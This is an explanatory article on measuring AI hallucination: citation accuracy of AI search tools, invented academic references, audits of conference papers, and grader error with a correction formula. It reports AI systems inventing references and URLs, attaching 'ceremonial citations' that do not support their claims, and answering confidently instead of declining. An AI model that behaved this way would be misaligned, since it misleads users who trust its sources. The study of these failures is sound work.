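
The rates are high partly because the questions call for specialised detail. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models declined to answer more often when asked about invented artworks and research papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues think a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure work in training, enough to encourage a guess but too little to answer correctly. The programming results fit this explanation, as DeepSeek-Chat had a rate of 49% in the very widely used language Python and 83% in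 the much less common Elixir.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

In an example on HalluHard's project page, a model states that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper by OpenAI's Wei and colleagues. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. The claim is therefore a hallucination, but a reader who checked only that the paper existed would miss it.

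Fan and colleagues report how often each check failed on the research questions. Subtracting the number of claims with a bad reference from the total number of hallucinations gives the number of claims whose reference is good but does not support them.

| | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported claim | Unsupported share of claims with a good reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 74% |
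| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 47% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6% | 46% | 49% |

With search, both models nearly always cited real sources. But about half of GPT-5.2's claims with a good reference went beyond what the source supported, compared with about a quarter of Opus's. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. This probably explains much of the gap, because GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopedias, which are easier to read.

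HalluHard also counts a claim as supported only if the source supports every part of it. If a claim has four parts, and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the claim will fail 34% of the time. FActScore would count the four parts as separate facts and give a rate of 10%. Rates from HalluHard and FActScore are therefore not comparable, even for the same answer.

People disagree about how closely a source must match a claim. One claim cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the idea that struggle is part of learning, and added sample questions that a physics teacher might ask. The checker rejected the claim because the questions were not in the book, while the human annotators accepted it. The two annotators disagreed on other claims because one wanted the source to use the claim's terms and the other accepted the same idea in different words.

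### Why later answers can be worse

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its earlier mistakes because it rereads the whole conversation before each answer. If its first answer invents a court case and the user asks how later courts applied that case, the model may invent the later decisions too.

They support this by tracing incorrect references on the research questions. GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers, and 34 of them (20%) appeared again in later answers. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, it was 16 of 433 (4%). So models repeat some of their mistakes, but most of the incorrect references did not reappear. The count does not include new errors based on old ones, such as the invented later decisions.

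The follow-up questions may also be harder. In law, at least, the model that writes them is told to ask a specific question about precedents, cases or principles, and specific questions tend to require more obscure facts. A tester could separate the two explanations by correcting the mistakes in the first answer and then asking the same follow-up. Comparing models on later answers is also difficult, because the follow-ups depend on what each model has already written, so models get different questions after the opening one.

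In programming conversations, the rates fell as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues observed that these conversations usually start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent code.

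## Citations given by AI search tools

AI search tools such as Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT with search provide links so readers can check the answers. The links can be faulty even when the answer is right, so a test of citations can give a very different figure from a test of facts.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose Ruth asks an AI search tool about Marrowby Bridge and gets an answer containing six statements. She opens every link.

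| Statement | Citation | What Ruth finds |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened to traffic in 1932 | Local history website | The page supports the statement |
| Edith Harrow designed it | Local history website | The page supports the statement |
| It cost £40,000 | Newspaper article | The link leads to an error page |
| Harrow won a medal for it | Harrow's obituary | The link opens the obituary of a different Edith Harrow |
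| It has five arches | Local history website | The page describes the bridge but doesn't mention arches |
| The mayor cut the ribbon in November 1931 | None | The newspaper archive supports this, but the answer has no link |

The last four rows each show a different failure: a link that doesn't work, a link to the wrong page, a page that doesn't support the statement, and a missing citation for a statement that a source would support. All six statements could still be true.

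Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. For example, if an answer has five citations and two of them support their statements, its precision is 2/5, or 40%. If two of its six statements are fully supported, its recall is 2/6, or 33%. Deleting the three faulty citations would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 33%.

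*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) used human judges to assess citations from four early AI search tools. It measured precision, the share of citations that supported their statements, and recall, the share of statements fully supported by citations. Microsoft's Bing Chat had higher precision than NeevaAI (89.5% versus 72.0%) but lower recall (58.7% versus 67.6%). Precision averaged 74.5% across the four tools, so about one citation in four did not support its statement.

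### Finding the source of an excerpt

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025, tested how well eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism randomly picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and selected an excerpt from each article by hand. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results. They gave every excerpt to every tool, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for the article's headline, original publisher, publication date and URL.

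The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, and xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3. The researchers graded the article, the publisher and the URL by hand. They asked for the date but did not grade it.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | All three were right |
| Correct but incomplete | Some were right and the rest were missing |
| Partially incorrect | Some were right and others were wrong |
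| Completely incorrect | All three were wrong or missing |
| Not provided | The tool gave no information |
| Crawler blocked | The publisher blocks the program that the tool uses to collect web pages |

Together the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%.

The Tow Center figures measure how well a tool can trace a passage to its source, which isn't what people usually use search tools for. Someone who asks how many people died in an earthquake can get the right number from any of dozens of reports, but only one article was correct for each excerpt in the test. Some tools linked to copies on Yahoo News or AOL. A reader can check a fact against a copy as well as against the original, although the publisher loses a visitor and the credit. The 60% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many statements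 in ordinary answers are false. The researchers acknowledge that their task may not reflect typical use, and they don't extend the findings to all models or news organisations.

Broken links were a large part of the problem for some tools. In 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, and it often invented a URL even when it had identified the right article. An answer with a wrong URL did not count as fully correct, so Grok 3's 94% error rate probably includes answers that named the right article. DeepSeek more often credited the wrong source, doing so for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

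The results also depend on how often a tool declines to answer. Some of the publishers block the tools' crawlers, and the researchers expected a tool to report that it couldn't find those articles. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined. Copilot declined more queries than it answered, although none of the publishers blocked its crawler. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, the paid versions, gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

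Although *National Geographic* blocks Perplexity's crawler and puts the articles behind a paywall, Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from the magazine. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, even though the newspaper's owner has a content partnership with OpenAI.

The Tow Center asked all the companies for comment, but only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve the accuracy of citations within answers and that it respects publishers' preferences. Microsoft said it follows the robots.txt standard.

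### Journalists' grades for answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, came closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers removed the blocks during the test.

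In all, 271 journalists graded the responses without knowing which assistant had written each one. The main results cover 2,709 responses to the shared questions and leave out another 353 to questions that individual broadcasters added. The journalists checked each response's accuracy and sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added a slant to the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave enough context. For each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

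They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses and an issue of any size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of responses, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The table breaks down the results by assistant. Its last column comes from the study's counts and leaves out the separate check of direct quotations.

| | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
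|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall. It accounted for 483 of the 848 responses with significant sourcing issues, and without it the overall rate of such issues would fall from 31% to 18%. Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, but that advantage disappears when inaccurate quotations are also counted, since all four assistants then fall between 18% and 22%.

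The prompt may have contributed to Gemini's result. The broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In 54% of its responses, Gemini credited information to a source in words but gave no link, or linked to a different organisation. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of responses. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been following the instruction in words only. If so, Gemini's rate could be lower for ordinary users, who rarely name a broadcaster in their questions.

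The sourcing category covers all four kinds of failure in Ruth's table. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found invented links to its own website, which could make readers think it had removed articles. Gemini attributed a claim about the Los Angeles fires to Canada's CBC News but linked to NPR in the United States. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which look thorough but do not support the claims. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its responses. Because the 31% figure combines these failures and counts whole responses, it can't be converted into citation precision or recall.

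A citation can also support a false statement. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. That link could pass a test of citation precision, because the article may well have reported a trial that was under way in 2006.

The share of responses with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, even though they used the same four assistants and translations of the same questions. Each broadcaster's set had only about 120 responses. Possible reasons the EBU gives for the spread include how well the assistants handled each language, how easily they could find a broadcaster's articles, and how strictly journalists graded. The study was not designed to separate these effects.

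The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names helps prevent bias in comparisons between assistants, but not in the overall 45% figure, which depends on where the journalists drew the line between a minor issue and a significant one. However, project teams at each broadcaster reviewed every issue that a journalist marked as significant.

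### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC had run a similar test with responses from December 2024. Comparing only its own results, it found that the share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 responses) to 37% (of 237). According to DW, Germany's international broadcaster, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content in the first round introduced factual errors.

The improvement varied by assistant and type of error. Significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25% for Gemini but did not fall for ChatGPT or Perplexity. Copilot's sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The number of BBC responses without any direct link fell from 25 to 1.

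Other changes make it hard to attribute the whole fall to better assistants. The first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which probably made the improvement look smaller. But the organisers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which are harder for assistants. This probably made the improvement look larger.

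### Further tests in 2026

Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research body, presented a replication in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports results similar to those from other countries and languages.

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the original figures of 45% and 31% in July 2026, over a year after the broadcasters had collected the responses. ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before the study came out.

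In May 2026 Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, published results from more than 3,100 questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so the larger figure includes answers with no false statements. Forum AI also reported that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors.

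Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with help from experts, so its rates are not directly comparable with the journalists' grades. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data. The other three companies did not comment to The Straits Times.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right, but Full Fact's chief executive described them as often incomplete, lacking context or poorly sourced. One question asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the 14,526 recorded up to 1 August and answered 12,210, which wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. Both starting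 figures were official, so a reader who found them on a cited page might not notice the error.

### Whether the cited page supports the statement

Checking whether a cited page supports a claim requires a person or program to read the page. Journalists in the EBU study sometimes needed several hours to check one response, and readers are unlikely to do the same. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 4% of people surveyed in 27 markets always or often click from a chatbot to the original source. That figure includes the many respondents who don't use chatbots for news, so the share among those who do could be much higher.

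Researchers have automated citation checking, mainly for deep research tools, which search many pages and write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (2025), from Salesforce AI Research, splits each answer into statements and compares them with the sources the tool lists. For each statement, it records which sources the answer cites and which sources support the statement, so it can distinguish a wrong citation from a statement that none of the listed sources supports. The Salesforce team used a language model as the judge and compared its ratings with those of human raters. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems.

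Other tests produce different ranges. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes results from two of them. On DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. DRACO grades against rubrics that include penalties, so its 65% is not necessarily a share of citations. The tasks and tools also differ, so the gap between 94% and 65% doesn't show that citations became worse.

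Whether dead links are counted can also change the result. According to the same 2026 paper, existing tests of deep research tools check whether a source backs a claim but not whether the cited URL exists. If Ruth left the dead link out of her count, two of the four remaining citations would support their statements, and precision would rise from 40% to 50%.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) separately measures whether a citation's link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the claim. When the tools searched more deeply, factual support consistently fell while the other two measures stayed stable, so a test limited to those two would have missed the decline. The paper suggests that support fell because the tools were overloaded with information. HalluHard similarly found that real references did not always support the claims they were cited for.

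It can also be difficult to judge whether a page supports a claim when the page contains all the right numbers. In the EBU study, ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source recorded 219 events, but researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of them, and found that climate change had intensified 25. That is 86% of the events investigated, whereas ChatGPT's answer implied 11%. A checker that only looked for the numbers 219 and 25 would have accepted the citation.

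Some deep research tools divide the work between several programs, so errors can arise at more stages. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, one program plans the report, others write short research notes, and another writes the final text. Human annotators compare sentences in the report with the plan, the notes and a list of verified web addresses. Each note numbers its own sources, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another, and annotators are instructed not to confuse them. A sentence can also match a note and still be wrong if the program that wrote the note misreported the web page. Developers who traced the error to the note would know which program to fix, but readers would still have a citation that does not support the sentence.

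## Invented academic references

When a user asks for academic literature, a model without web search has to recall titles, authors and dates from training, and some of the works it lists may not exist. The number that appear not to exist depends partly on how a tester checks each reference and which mistakes the tester tolerates.

### How to check a reference

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, searched for each reference's title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Software looked for close matches, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They also followed each reference's identifier, such as a DOI (a code that points to one publication), to see where it led. They called a reference "verifiable" if its title and an identifier both led to the same real paper, a "partial match" if only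 the title matched a real paper, and "fabricated" if the title matched nothing.

A working DOI doesn't prove that a reference is real. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* that 21 of the 33 DOIs GPT-4o attached to invented references led to real but unrelated articles.

Suppose Ruth asks a model for literature on Marrowby Bridge, and it lists "The Steel Arches of Marrowby" by Peter Lund and Grace Webb, 1994. An article with exactly that title exists, but Helen Cole and Amir Shah wrote it in 1987. Published studies differ on whether such a reference would count as a hallucination.

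Studies use different rules to decide whether a reference is invented. Walters and Wilder (*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, 2023) counted a work as real only if both the title and the authors matched or nearly matched. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (*Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, 2024) counted a reference as hallucinated if any two of the title, first author and year were wrong. Naser (*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 2026) awarded up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and required 80 for a confirmed match. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (*GhostCite*, 2026) compared only the titles.

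| | Only the year is wrong | Only the authors are wrong | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | real | invented | invented |
| Chelli and colleagues | real | real | invented |
| Naser | real | real | invented |
| Xu and colleagues | real | real | real |

Ruth could defend either verdict on her reference. A librarian could find the article from its title, but anyone who looked for more work by Lund and Webb on the bridge would find nothing.

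Testers can also mistake a real paper for an invented one, because databases are incomplete and software can miss a match. Naser had a language model search the web for 75 references that the software had labelled hallucinated, and it judged 8 of them real. The main rates also appear to count references that scored 65 to 79 points as hallucinated, although the same check found 71 of 75 such references genuine. Naser calls the rates conservative, but both kinds of error would make them too high.

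The check may be unreliable because it relied on a language model. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them valid, the models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Early studies

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews on subjects such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414. Only 2% of the invented articles named a journal that didn't exist, so a reader who checked only whether the journal was real would have caught almost none of them.

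Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's also contained mistakes, such as a wrong year or page number. If those counted as hallucinations too, the rates would be about 74% and 38%.

Chelli and colleagues set a more specialised task, using 11 systematic reviews on disorders of the shoulder's rotator cuff. A systematic review tries to collect every study that meets stated criteria. They gave the criteria to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard and asked for matching trials. GPT-3.5 invented 40% of its references, GPT-4 29% and Bard 91%. For each request, they tried two prompts, one of which set a minimum number of papers, and kept the response with more references. This may have raised the rates.

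GPT-4's rate was 37 percentage points lower than GPT-3.5's in the first study but only 11 points lower in the second. The subjects, prompts and rules all differed, so neither gap is a general measure of how much the model had improved. A low rate of invention also doesn't make a list useful. In the second study, only 16 of GPT-4's 119 references were among the trials that the human reviewers had used.

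### Newer models

Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026, all without search. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. They counted a reference as real if the paper existed, whether or not it supported the passage. Fifty of the passages originally contained an invented reference, so some may have made claims for which no suitable paper exists.

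The models invented references in 55% of the 24,518 responses, but that average mixes flagship models with very small ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, and Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, had the highest, 98%. But Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52% of the time, and it invented 21% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented 13% and declined less than 3% of the time, so it did better than Opus 4.8 on the questions it answered.

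Sonnet 4.5's failure rate is 13% if only wholly invented papers count, but 80% if the title, identifier, journal, year and listed authors must all be correct. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the stricter measure, with 55% of its responses passing. Across the models, the usual fault in a verifiable reference was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors.

The table compares four of the models that appear in more than one of the recent studies. The last column includes partial matches and declined responses.

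| | Invented, Xu and colleagues | Invented, Naser | Not verifiable, Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14% | 29% | 55% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 34% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | not tested | 65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | not tested | 49% | 98% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the rates differ widely. One reason is that a verifiable reference needs a correct identifier as well as a real title. Another is probably how much choice the model had. Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references in a field of computer science, and a model can fill much of that list with famous papers. Filling a gap in a particular biomedical passage requires a more specific reference.

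The number of references a model lists can also affect its rate. GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate of Naser's ten models, 11%, but it listed only about half as many references as most of the others, so it may have stopped before it ran out of real papers it could cite. Xu and colleagues prevented this by requiring an exact number of references and forbidding an empty list, and the larger GPT-5 invented 51% of its references.

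Counting vague references can also make a model's rate of invented references look lower. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* reports a small test of questions about surgery for hypospadias, a condition of the penis present from birth. ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of its 33 references, or 15%. The paper classes another 21 as general mentions of guidelines, with no details to check. Excluding those, the model invented 5 of 12 references, or 42%.

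### Obscure subjects and recent papers

Models invent more references on subjects with less literature. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one about the disorder in general and one about digital treatments for it. GPT-4o invented 6% of the references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less than depression. The rate was higher in the digital treatment review than in the general one for binge eating disorder (46% compared with 17%), but lower for body dysmorphic disorder (24% compared with 32%). Each of these four rates comes from a single review, so one bad list could account for much of a difference.

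The pattern also appears in larger samples. In Xu and colleagues' test, the average rate ranged from 29% for research on language processing to 80% for research on digital libraries. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an earlier study found that models describe more frequently cited papers more accurately. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models make errors on facts that are rare in their training text.

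Models make more errors when citing recent papers. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Many papers from 2025 would have been too new to be in the training data. Naser asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, and all of them did worse on recent work, with combined error rates of 74% for recent work and 55% for seminal work. Both rates are above the 42% for the whole dataset, so they apparently cover only part of it.

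Real references also recur more often than invented ones, presumably because models recall the same well-known papers but make up different titles. When at least three of Naser's models listed the same work, it was real 96% of the time.

### Whether search helps

Search reduced invented references on HalluHard's research questions, as would be expected when a model can copy a reference instead of recalling it. But Xu and colleagues found no such benefit. Their average rate of invented references was 53% without search and 55% with it, and GPT-5's rate rose from 43% to 59%.

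Xu and colleagues turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together, through an outside service, and acknowledge that this may not have activated each company's own search tools. The rate changed by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models, as expected if those models had not searched. The result is therefore weak evidence that search does not help.

Tests of finished products also give mixed results.

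- *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports no invented references in lists of up to ten papers on cardiology. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the 11th item and nine of them on one emerging topic.
- *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found inventions from every chat tool except OpenEvidence, a medical tool that may draw on existing search systems.
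- *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* gives a rate of 7% for 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, but fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail.

### Invented references in published papers

Audits of published papers examine reference lists that authors have already had a chance to correct. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI detection, ran its checking tool on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report the results in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), human experts at the company confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers. Those 53 papers make up 1.1% of the papers scanned. Press accounts varied. Fortune (2026) reported "hundreds" of invented references, and The Decoder's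 *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* put the number of affected papers at 51.

A different audit produced a much higher figure for the same conference. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two likely hallucinated references. It counts a reference as hallucinated if the title is real but the author list is substantially wrong, so Ruth's reference to Lund and Webb would qualify. It ignores wrong years and venues.

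Other audits suggest the problem is growing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at a computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

False alarms are a bigger problem in audits of published papers than in tests of models, because almost all published references are real. When Xu and colleagues rechecked 400 model-generated references that their tool had flagged, they confirmed 392 of the flags. The same tool then flagged 2,530 references in published papers, of which 739 were invalid, 1,301 were valid, and the rest pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to sort them.

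A checker that catches most invented references may therefore still be wrong about many of the references it flags. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 94 of GPTZero's 100 invented references, but its developers didn't test it on real ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that another AI conference, ICLR 2026, rejected papers after an automated check and reported a significant false-positive rate.

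### Why audits do not give a model's rate

Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid references among 2.2 million, about 0.03%. These appeared in 604 of 56,381 papers, or 1.07%. The share of papers is about 32 times the share of references because a paper has 39 references on average and is counted if even one is invalid. If the invalid references were spread at random, the earlier formula for response-level rates would give 1.3% of papers. The actual share is lower because some papers have several. Topaz and colleagues found an extreme case in an earlier audit, a surgery paper in which 18 of 30 references were invented.

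Some of these references have nothing to do with language models. In Xu and colleagues' audit, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT existed. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. One wrong title for a real paper appeared in 16 papers, perhaps because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

Even if every invalid reference came from a model, neither percentage would be the model's hallucination rate, because both also depend on how often authors use the model and how many invented references they catch. Suppose authors take 1% of their references from a model that invents 30% of them, and miss one invented reference in ten. The share of invented references in print is then 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03%. If they take 10% of their references from a model that invents 3%, and still miss one in ten, the share is the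 same, so an audit can't distinguish a bad model that authors seldom use from a better one that they use often.

Authors probably remove many invented references before publication. In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 31 of the 75 who used AI tools said they got invented references often or very often when they asked a chatbot for literature. But 13 of the 75 had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading it.

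## Automated graders and how they disagree

Most hallucination rates now depend on a language model that labels another model's answers. The tester gives this grader the question, the reference answer, the response and a rubric with rules and examples for each label. In AA-Omniscience, the grader replies A for correct, B for incorrect, C for partly correct or D for not attempted, and a program counts the letters.

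### Answers that graders dispute

The correct label for a rounded number can be unclear even when the rubric covers rounding. Jackson and colleagues' rubric accepts "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is "100 million", because the two agree to the last significant figure. A later example labels "28.1 million" only partly correct when the reference is 28 million, because it gives more detail than necessary. A grader could defend either label for a similar answer, and the choice affects the AA rate, which leaves out only fully correct answers.

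Whether a shortened answer passes can depend on what it names. "Michelle" is correct when the question asks for the name of Barack Obama's wife, because the reader can assume the surname, but "1.5" is incorrect for version 1.5.0 of the programming library NumPy, because version numbers must match exactly.

Testers also disagree about how to classify hedged answers. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, counts a wrong answer given with hesitation as an error but not a hallucination, whereas OpenAI's SimpleQA rule makes no exception for hesitation. Two annotators using the Halluscoring protocol had a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.94 to 0.98 on each of 17 models' answers. People can apply a clear rule very consistently, even if other testers would have chosen a different one.

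The hardest disputes are over responses that add something to a correct answer. Suppose a question asks when Marrowby Bridge opened, the reference answer is 1932, and the bridge's designer, Edith Harrow, died in 1958. The table shows how three rules would label three responses.

| Response | Judge only the requested fact | Also reject false details | Reject anything not in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
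| "1932" | sound | sound | sound |
| "1932. Edith Harrow designed it." | sound | sound | hallucination |
| "1932, the year Edith Harrow died." | sound | hallucination | hallucination |

SimpleQA Verified uses the first rule. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared the other two. Three small open models answered the same 300 questions, and one person labelled all 900 answers, counting an answer as hallucinated only if it contradicted the reference or included a false detail. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81.

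Seven language models then judged the answers, once with a strict prompt based on the third rule and once with a factual prompt based on the second. The table gives the share of Mistral-7B's answers that each judge flagged, calculated from the published error counts. The human annotator had flagged 51%.

| Judge | Strict prompt | Factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 54% |
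| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 52% |

With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the annotator considered sound, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28. Both are large commercial models, and their kappas with the annotator were much closer with the factual prompt, at 0.62 and 0.71, so the gap probably comes from how each model interprets a strict instruction. Many of the false alarms were due to extra material in the answers. When Valjakka and colleagues removed this material from a set of answers, the share of sound answers flagged under the strict prompt fell from 53% to 23%.

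A measured rate can also be close to the human one even when many of the individual labels are wrong. With the factual prompt, Qwen2.5-7B flagged 47% of Llama-3-8B's answers, and the annotator flagged 45%. But Qwen wrongly flagged 42 answers and missed 35 hallucinations, so about a quarter of its 300 labels were wrong.

### How a grader's errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real hallucinations it catches, and its specificity, t, is the share of sound answers it passes. If the true hallucination rate is r, the grader correctly flags a share r·s of all the answers. The sound answers make up 1 − r of the total, and it wrongly flags 1 − t of those. Therefore

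observed rate = r·s + (1 − r)(1 − t).

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and grades 1,000 answers.

| True rate | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 13.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 47.5% |

Low rates are distorted most, because nearly all the answers are sound, and wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than there are real hallucinations. At a true rate of 2%, 49 of the 67 flags are wrong. This grader overstates the hallucination rate when the true rate is below one third and understates it when the true rate is higher.

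Grading errors also make models look more alike. A model with a true rate of 10% hallucinates five times as often as one with a rate of 2%, but the observed rates differ by only a factor of two. The ranking of the two models stays correct as long as the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

r = (observed rate + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

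For an observed rate of 6.7%, the corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85, or 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model graders and gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. A tester estimates s and t from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers labeled by people.

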